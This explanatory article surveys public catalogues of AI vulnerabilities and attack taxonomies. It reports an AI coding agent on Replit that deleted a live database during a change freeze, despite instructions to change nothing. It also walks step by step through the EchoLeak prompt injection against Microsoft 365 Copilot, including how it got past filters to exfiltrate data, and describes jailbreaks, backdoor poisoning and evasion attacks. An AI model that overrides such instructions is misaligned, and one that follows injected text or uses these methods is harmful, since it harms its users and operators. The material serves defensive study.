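# Shared catalogues of AI vulnerabilities and whether they prevent failures

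## What is an AI vulnerability, and what do catalogues of them record?

An AI vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific AI product that someone can exploit, for example to read data they have no right to see. Standards bodies, security organisations and researchers keep public catalogues of these flaws, the general types of mistake behind them, the methods attackers use, and incidents in which an AI system has harmed someone. These catalogues grew out of ones that the software industry has kept since 1999, and people maintain them in the same hope that developers who can look up how earlier systems failed will avoid repeating those failures. Whether that can work depends partly on what an entry contains, which differs considerably between catalogues. EchoLeak, a case from 2025, illustrates most of these differences.

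### The EchoLeak case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant built on a language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting what comes next. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chat history and adds what it finds to the text the model works from. Only employees can use their organisation's Copilot, but the search includes emails sent to them by anyone, including people outside the organisation.

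In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, found a way to use that opening. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described a chain of steps, most of which got past a separate safeguard:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. Microsoft had a filter to catch such text, but the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient and the filter missed it.
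2. Later the employee asks Copilot about some work matter. The search picks up the email along with internal documents, and all of it enters the model's input together.
3. The model acts on the email's instructions. It selects sensitive material and writes it into a web address inside its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links from answers, but its filter did not recognise this form of link.
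4. The employee's browser loads the address automatically, as it would load a picture. A browser rule blocks unknown sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service that the rule trusted, and the service passed the data to the attacker's server.

Security people call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never clicks on anything malicious. The term is slightly exaggerated. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the employee still has to start a conversation with Copilot before the email can do any damage.

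Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the details on 11 June, after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on a customer.

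### Weakness, vulnerability, technique, failure mode, incident

A weakness is a type of mistake that can recur across many products. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains several of the catalogues, defines it as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The core weakness in EchoLeak is a design that passes text from strangers and text from the user to the model as one undivided input. Many other products share it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

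A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. EchoLeak, numbered CVE-2025-32711, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft closed in May 2025. Willison's dozen other products had their own vulnerabilities.

The attack technique was indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model depart from its developer's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Many writers use the term loosely. Reddy and Gujral, for example, describe prompt injection as both a kind of attack and a "vulnerability class".

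A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker. In this case, the assistant acted on text its user had not written and drew on data that the text's author had no right to see. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". In principle, a colleague's innocent email containing a request meant for a person could trigger the same behaviour.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under wider definitions, nearly did. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts alleged harms and near-harms as incidents and files potential harms separately as "issues".

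It is debatable whether EchoLeak was an incident. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, and they write that it was the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to take data out of a production system. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry covers failures of AI agents (systems that act through tools as well as producing text), class it as demonstrated rather than realised, because no source documents harm to a customer. Their reading fits the facts better. The distinction also matters for counting failures, because 285 of the registry's 487 records came from researchers' demonstrations or from flaws that finders disclosed responsibly, and only 5 of those 285 involved realised harm.

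### CVE, CWE, the NVD and the KEV catalogue

Four catalogues of ordinary software flaws supply the model that the AI lists copy or extend.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a short record, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA with the most appropriate remit, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one. If it declines, or doesn't respond for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, the decision passes to a body higher in the programme. Microsoft is the CNA for its own products. The copy of the EchoLeak record in the public database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and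 published the record on 11 June. The record describes the flaw in one sentence as AI command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It leaves out the email, the filters and the chain of steps. Microsoft gave the case one number, although Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain. A CVE record is mainly an identifier, so a developer who wanted to learn how to avoid EchoLeak would need Ravia's account.

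The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness. Its entries range from very abstract weaknesses to ones specific to a single programming language, and one type of weakness can be the root cause of the vulnerabilities in many CVE records. Of the four catalogues, CWE is the most directly aimed at prevention. MITRE says CWE's main goal is to stop vulnerabilities at the source by teaching designers and programmers which mistakes to avoid before a product ships, when avoiding them is cheapest. A companion list, CAPEC, covers common methods attackers use to exploit these weaknesses. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a broad CWE entry for injection flaws.

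The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds details to CVE records that security teams need to act on them: severity scores, the type of weakness, and product identifiers that software can match against an inventory. The scores run from 0 to 10 and involve judgement. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the NVD's analysts gave it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that an attacker could work remotely and without any privileges, but only Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter data as well as read it.

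Second opinions like this one are becoming rarer. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop routinely scoring vulnerabilities that the CNA had already scored, and that it would add details promptly only to priority records. It made both changes because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the priorities are vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and vulnerabilities in software that federal agencies use or that the government defines as critical.

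The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a much narrower list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set it up in November 2021 with a directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines (CISA, 2021). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in real attacks, and a clear action for the affected organisation to take. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even against decoy systems, but security research and proofs of concept do not. EchoLeak does not qualify, because CISA's assessment in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none" and customers had no action to take. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that bases the urgency of a fix on four factors: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue,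 whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain.

### Why AI strains the model

These catalogues work best for errors that occur at an identifiable place in a product, affect only some versions, and are corrected by a vendor patch that customers install. EchoLeak fits this description only in part. Ravia classes the route around the browser rule as a traditional vulnerability, and engineers know how to tighten a rule, but the prompt injection at EchoLeak's core fits badly.

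Copilot acted on strangers' emails because of its training, not because anyone wrote code telling it to. A language model's output is probabilistic, so the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Ravia's team had to work to raise the odds that Copilot's search would pick up the email at all. A CVE record has a field for the affected version, and Microsoft entered a dash there in EchoLeak's record. The lack of a version is partly unrelated to AI, because Copilot is a hosted service and, as with any cloud software, Microsoft can change it at any time without issuing a new version to customers.

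The harder problem is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An older attack, SQL injection, had a similar cause. A visitor to a website typed database commands into a form, and the database executed them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. Reddy and Gujral argue that checking the format of the input cannot give language models the same protection, because natural language has no fixed format to check. They propose, among other defences, marking outside text with tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. That would probably help, but only to the extent that the model follows that instruction, and the attack was possible because a model failed to observe such boundaries.

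A fix for an AI vulnerability is often weaker than a fix for ordinary software. Microsoft's changes reportedly included stripping certain links and images from incoming content and adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Such measures block one route of attack but leave the underlying weakness in place, and an assistant that ignores outside email will miss relevant email. Retraining the model or the filter makes failure less likely but still possible, and Ravia notes that good examples of real prompt injections to train on are scarce.

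Customers usually don't need to do anything about a vulnerability in a hosted product. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a later Copilot flaw that also exposed information over a network. The company explains there that it has already dealt with the problem and issued the number for transparency. Developers of similar products could still use such a record to prevent failures, but this one also describes the flaw in only one sentence, so they can learn little from it.

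Ravia proposes giving flaws more specific names, by analogy with buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows on the stack, the memory that keeps track of running functions. Ravia says this name was extremely important in developing "stack canaries", marker values that reveal an overflow before an attacker can exploit it, and that the name "LLM scope violation" would help develop defences for AI in the same way. This is plausible, but Ravia offers no evidence that the earlier name helped, and Aim, which proposes the new category, has developed a commercial defence against it.

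Finally, AI systems can cause harm when no one is attacking them. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. CVE has no obvious place for such an event because its definition of a vulnerability requires an exploitable flaw or a breach of security policy. Kumar and colleagues found no attacker in 92 of their 487 records, and 87 of those 92 involved actual harm. Their registry is a selection of public reports, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail, but they show how much a catalogue limited to attacks would leave out.

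### What one entry stands for

Different AI catalogues cover different things, much as the software ones do. NIST sorts attacks into classes, MITRE ATLAS records attackers' techniques, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks risks. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects flaws in models and datasets, including bias and poor performance. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, record events.

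| Catalogue | What one entry is | Publisher | Began |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vulnerability | CVE Program, with MITRE as secretariat | 1999 |
| NVD | CVE record with added scores and product data | NIST | 2005 |
| CWE | Weakness | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | 2006 |
| KEV catalogue | Vulnerability that attackers have exploited | CISA | 2021 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Attack class | NIST | 2024 (first final edition) |
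| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | MITRE | 2021 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risk | OWASP | 2023 |
| AVID | Vulnerability, or a report of one | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | 2022 |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Responsible AI Collaborative | 2020 |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incident or hazard | OECD | 2023 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed event, attack campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | Kumar and colleagues | 2026 |

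The size of a catalogue is a poor guide to how much has gone wrong because catalogues count such different units. According to figures that Krawczyk and colleagues cite, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026, describing only 1,366 incidents. Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates among 602 candidates to leave 487 records, and one record can cover a whole campaign of attacks.

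## Which attacks do standards bodies list?

The most detailed official list of attacks on AI is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), numbered AI 100-2e2025. It sorts attacks into classes and describes how each one works, which defences exist and where those defences fail. It doesn't try to cover all the research in the field, which produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

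NIST's classes cover attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data. They exclude ordinary break-ins, which older security taxonomies cover, and failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy.

### How NIST sorts an attack

NIST sorts attacks along five axes, starting with whether the system is predictive or generative. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, such as "spam" for an email, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Each type has its own taxonomy because some attacks apply only to systems that generate content.

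The next axis is the stage of the system's life: the attacker interferes either with training or with the finished model in use.

An attacker may try to make the system unusable (availability), make it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract information (privacy). Privacy here includes secrets about the model, which most security specialists would classify under confidentiality. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

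Capability is what the attacker can control. For predictive AI, this may be the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use or the source code, or the attacker may only be able to send queries. NIST's sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but not label them. The list for generative AI is shorter and includes "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

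The last axis is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it when testing a defence against the worst case.

On these axes, EchoLeak was an attack on a generative system in use. The attacker's goal was to breach privacy, and they controlled a resource (the email) but knew little about the model's internals. NIST's index gives each class of attack an identifier, and EchoLeak fits at least two classes: indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039).

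The identifiers resemble those of a catalogue, but NIST assigned them less consistently than the CVE Program assigns its numbers. Model poisoning has three identifiers, while indirect prompt injection has one that appears under three goals. The index lists supply-chain attacks alongside the goals, although a supply chain is a route of attack. It also omits two identifiers that appear in the body of the report. On the status page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST acknowledges an error on one page of the index and plans to correct it in a later revision. These flaws would matter to anyone using the identifiers to label records, but they matter little to a reader who wants to understand the attacks.

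| Attack class | Type of AI | What the attacker typically controls | Main goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive | Inputs to the finished model | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Both | Training data, the model or its code | Availability, integrity |
| Privacy attacks | Both | Queries | Privacy |
| Supply-chain attacks | Both | Data, models or components from outside suppliers | Various |
| Direct prompting | Generative | Queries | Misuse, privacy, integrity |
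| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Content that the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker usually wants the alteration to be small enough that a person would notice nothing odd. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

This can be written as an optimisation problem. Take a classifier f and an input x that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

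minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. It may be the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, the largest change to any single feature, or the number of features changed. An attacker who will accept any wrong label only needs f(x + δ) to differ from f(x).

For a linear classifier the problem has an exact solution. Suppose a malware filter measures two features of a file and computes the score

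s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

The filter blocks a file if its score is above zero. A file with features (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the filter blocks it. The smallest change that brings the score to zero is in the direction opposite the weights (3, 4). The weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the distance to the boundary is the score divided by this length, or 5 / 5 = 1. The attacker changes the features by (−0.6, −0.8). The new file, (1.4, 0.2), scores 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0, and any further step in the same direction gets it past the filter. Changing only the first feature would take a shift of about 1.67, and changing only the second would take 1.25.

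When there are many features, the change to each one can be much smaller. For example, a linear classifier might score an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, using weights that are all +1 or −1. If the image scores 50, an attacker can lower the score to 0 by shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the right direction. That is a little more than one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale, which nobody would see.

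Deep neural networks aren't linear, so the attacker has no exact formula and must search. Attackers usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of fixed size in every feature, much like the pixel example. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the permitted amount of change.

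A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can estimate it by querying the model and watching how the answers change. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. This often works because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

Researchers have also carried out evasion attacks with physical objects. They printed glasses frames that misled facial recognition, and put black and white stickers on road signs that a classifier then misread.

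Real attackers seem to need much less mathematics. In one case NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring the image. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. NIST reasonably counts these as evasion too, but a defence against tiny pixel changes would not have helped much against a mask.

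The defences have a poor record. In one study, researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and in another they defeated 13 proposed defences. NIST considers three approaches to have held up:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It is expensive, and it usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result, but only for some inputs and some measures of size.
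- Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays the same within a given range of inputs. The computing cost is high, and the methods don't scale well to large networks.

All three therefore reduce accuracy or require more computation. According to NIST, designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is still an open problem.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens during training. In the simplest kind, the attacker tries to ruin the whole model. Researchers showed this in 2008 by training a spam filter on "spam" messages stuffed with words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

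Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

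Attackers who poison training data often can't choose its labels. A company that trains a malware detector may collect files from the public but label them with its own antivirus tools. "Clean-label" attacks work without control over the labels, though they typically need more poisoned examples.

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself. This is a particular worry in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, because a compromised device can send a harmful update.

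Poisoning is hard in practice because it requires some control over training, but NIST gives three real cases, all involving systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours on Twitter, where users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, which led to that family being misclassified.

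The most common defence is to clean the training data. One early method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Such checks work best against attacks that damage the whole model, because the damage lowers its ordinary accuracy scores. They can miss backdoors, since a backdoored model can score well on every normal test.

Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model for signs of one. Most assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in an image, but newer triggers vary with the input or spread across it. Defences also face a theoretical limit, because without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

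Some defences against data poisoning come with a proof. In one, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on the answer. Each added poisoned example falls into one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. If the winning answer leads by 21 votes, ten poisoned examples can reduce its lead to no less than 1, so the answer stands. The guarantee covers only a limited number of poisoned examples, and NIST notes that applying such techniques to very large models remains a challenge.

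### Privacy attacks

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. A common method uses the model's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the correct answer. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was one of them.

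Reconstruction attacks recover training data, and property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. An attacker can sometimes obtain text directly from a generative model by supplying the beginning of a passage that the model memorised. This is more likely to work on larger models and when the attacker already knows part of the passage.

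In model extraction, an attacker studies a model's answers to many queries and tries to learn its design or parameters, or to build a copy that behaves the same way. Exact copying is impossible in general, but researchers have used ordinary queries to recover a layer of some commercial language models, up to symmetries. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because it gives an attacker with black-box access something closer to white-box access.

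The main defence of training data is differential privacy. The developer adds random noise to the computation so that no single record can affect the result very much. In its pure form, the definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set S of possible results of the computation A, it requires

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. Such small values reduce accuracy, so practitioners often choose large ones. NIST cites ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census. Under the pure definition, this would let the probability change by a factor of about 330 million, which is close to no formal guarantee. The actual protection is probably much better, because the calculation assumes a worst case, but it is hard to tell how much better. NIST therefore recommends testing it,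 for example by planting recognisable records in the training data and trying to extract them.

Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction. It doesn't protect against model extraction, and several studies found that it failed against property inference. Providers can also limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that well-resourced attackers can get around such measures.

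### Supply-chain attacks

Most organisations build their AI systems partly from web data, someone else's model and outside software. NIST's supply-chain class covers attacks through these dependencies, which often involve poisoning the data or model before the organisation obtains it.

Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images. Some of the domains later expire, and an attacker can buy them and replace the pictures. A publisher can guard against this by releasing cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the original files, so that anyone who downloads a file can check that it is unchanged. This check does not detect files that were already malicious when the publisher computed the hashes.

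A poisoned model is harder to deal with. Researchers have shown that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning by the next developer and further safety training. Developers also can't audit a model's parameters by reading them, as they can with open-source code. NIST describes early work on finding backdoors by studying a model's internals. It advises developers to treat outside models as untrusted components and to limit the harm those models' outputs could do.

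### Direct prompting

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is a user of the system. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Other attacks extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, or manipulate the tools an agent can use.

NIST gives two explanations of why hand-written jailbreaks work. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals can conflict, and an attacker can phrase a harmful request so that the model follows it. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. A model may learn an uncommon language in general training, for instance, even though its safety training contains hardly any examples in that language. Attackers can also automate the search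 for jailbreaks, using one model to write attempts and another to judge the results.

NIST uses the term "direct prompt injection" only when the user's text competes with instructions that should have higher authority, such as the system prompt. But its index labels the whole class "prompt injection".

The defences include safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, testing before release, monitoring, and limits on what users can do, and each has gaps. Filters built on language models can themselves be attacked, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Testing can underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck would find. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have proved reversible. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues concluded that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, and recommended that developers designing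 systems assume a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. The attacker plants text in something the model will read, as in EchoLeak. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

EchoLeak was an attack on privacy, but planted text can also make an assistant give a false summary, hide certain sources or recommend a fraudulent product. It can disable a function such as search, or keep the model busy with a pointless task. NIST also describes emails that spread like a computer worm. An assistant reads one, follows its instructions and sends similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

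Developers can train models to give outside text less authority, mark that text so the model can recognize it, or filter out anything that looks like an instruction. NIST states that none of these offers full protection. As an alternative, it describes a design in which one model with no access to anything sensitive reads the untrusted text, and a second model with the permissions receives only a restricted form of the result. Such a design would plausibly have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have made the assistant less useful, because much of its appeal was that its answers drew freely on both emails and files.

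The defences against every class of attack rest mainly on experience. Modern cryptography often comes with a proof that it is secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine learning methods do not. For some defences, including watermarking, researchers have proved that complete protection is impossible. A developer who looks up a class in NIST's taxonomy will usually find ways to reduce the risk and an account of how attackers have got past them. The CWE entry for SQL injection offers a programmer more, because the standard fix works.

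### From the 2023 edition to agents

NIST published the previous edition in January 2024, although its number carries the year 2023. The most important change since then is in how NIST classifies the goals of attacks on generative AI. The earlier edition had an "abuse" category for attackers who used indirect prompt injection to turn a system to their own purposes, such as fraud or spreading malware. In 2025 NIST moved these cases to the integrity category and created a "misuse" category for people who get around a system's restrictions. Records labelled "abuse" under the earlier edition are therefore not equivalent to records labelled "misuse" under the 2025 edition.

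The 2025 edition also introduced the index of identifiers, widened "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting", and added co-authors from the US and UK government AI institutes. Its new section on agents is only two paragraphs long. The section notes that agents are vulnerable to the same attacks as the models inside them, and that the consequences can be worse because an agent can run code or send data. It describes research on agent security as at an early stage.

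That was a fair description in March 2025, but companies have since put agents into wide use, and this part of the taxonomy now looks thin. NIST planned yearly updates, but its page for the 2025 edition lists no newer one. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Neither step added classes of attack to the taxonomy.

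### Guidance, requirements and law

NIST's report is voluntary and creates no legal duty, and the same is true of the newest international document, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), usually called ISO/IEC 27090. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published it on 14 October 2026 for any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, says the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each. They include poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, so the standard overlaps heavily with NIST's report. The guide criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. ISO lists a companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, as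 still under development.

ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, starts from what organisations should do. It published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles in it, divided into 72 trackable items. ETSI then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a British government code of practice.

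ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes few attacks itself and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's 2023 edition, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP. Its own text consists of provisions, such as that developers "shall" document where they obtained public training data so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. Developers and operators "shall" also analyse threats, but the document uses the weaker "should" for addressing data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from outputs) and membership inference. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but in none of the provisions.

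ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. A company has to follow the standard only if a law or a contract requires it.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The last item is not an attack, and the list omits prompt injection. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for most of those systems.

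Article 15 is too short to specify which measures are sufficient, so two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard that does. Their May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems listed in Article 15(5). One additional clause covers threats to generative AI without this breakdown, although the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning is wider than NIST's and includes tampering with data that a finished system retrieves, which NIST treats as indirect prompt injection. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use alternative measures as long as they justify the choice in their documentation.

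The public enquiry on the draft standard, prEN 18282, ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for it (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, companies could be following a text with known faults.

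Using the finished standard will be optional, but providers will have a strong incentive to do so. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced such a listing on 19 October 2026 for EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI. EN 18286 doesn't replace the cybersecurity standard.

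China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, has a much wider scope. It covers risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and broader effects on society. The technical risks include poisoned training data, adversarial attacks and model theft, as well as problems that NIST excludes, such as bias and unreliable output. The framework recommends countermeasures but has no legal force of its own. China's binding rules are in separate regulations, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services.

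| Document | Status | Describes attacks | Sets requirements | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Published March 2025 | In detail | No | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | About a page each | No, guidance only | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Briefly | Yes | Only those whom a law or contract obliges to follow it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | In force since 2024, with later dates of application | Names them | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems, once the rules apply |
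| prEN 18282 | Draft, enquiry closed July 2026 | Defines them and gives examples | Yes | Nobody; compliance will be optional |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Released September 2025 | As part of a wider list of risks | No, recommendations only | Nobody |

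## How does MITRE ATLAS record attackers' methods?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI. NIST's taxonomy explains how each class of attack works, but ATLAS is better suited to tracing an attack from start to finish. An attack usually involves several steps, some of which have little to do with AI.

### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

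MITRE copied the structure of ATLAS from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Mitigations are measures defenders can take against techniques. Case studies break particular attacks into steps and match each step to a technique.

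MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, listed 16 tactics in July 2026. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers every way of reaching a model, from sending queries to a public service to obtaining all its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

An analyst could break EchoLeak down like this:

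| Tactic | Technique | What happened in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting | The researchers worded the email so that Microsoft's filter missed it |
| Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The email arrived in a mailbox that Copilot searches |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Copilot followed the email's instructions |
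| Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Copilot picked out sensitive material from the employee's documents |
| Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering | The employee's browser loaded a web address containing the data |

"RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the way Copilot searches documents before it answers. At least three of these entries are older than Aim's publication of EchoLeak in June 2025. MITRE created the entry for indirect prompt injection in October 2023. The entry for response rendering, from April 2025, describes almost exactly how the data left Copilot. A developer could therefore have looked up the core of the attack before Aim published the details.

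ATLAS follows ATT&CK, whose vocabulary many security teams already know, so they can describe the AI and non-AI steps of an attack in the same terms. But MITRE now has to keep the two catalogues consistent. In April 2026 it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced, but ATLAS still had a single tactic of that name in July.

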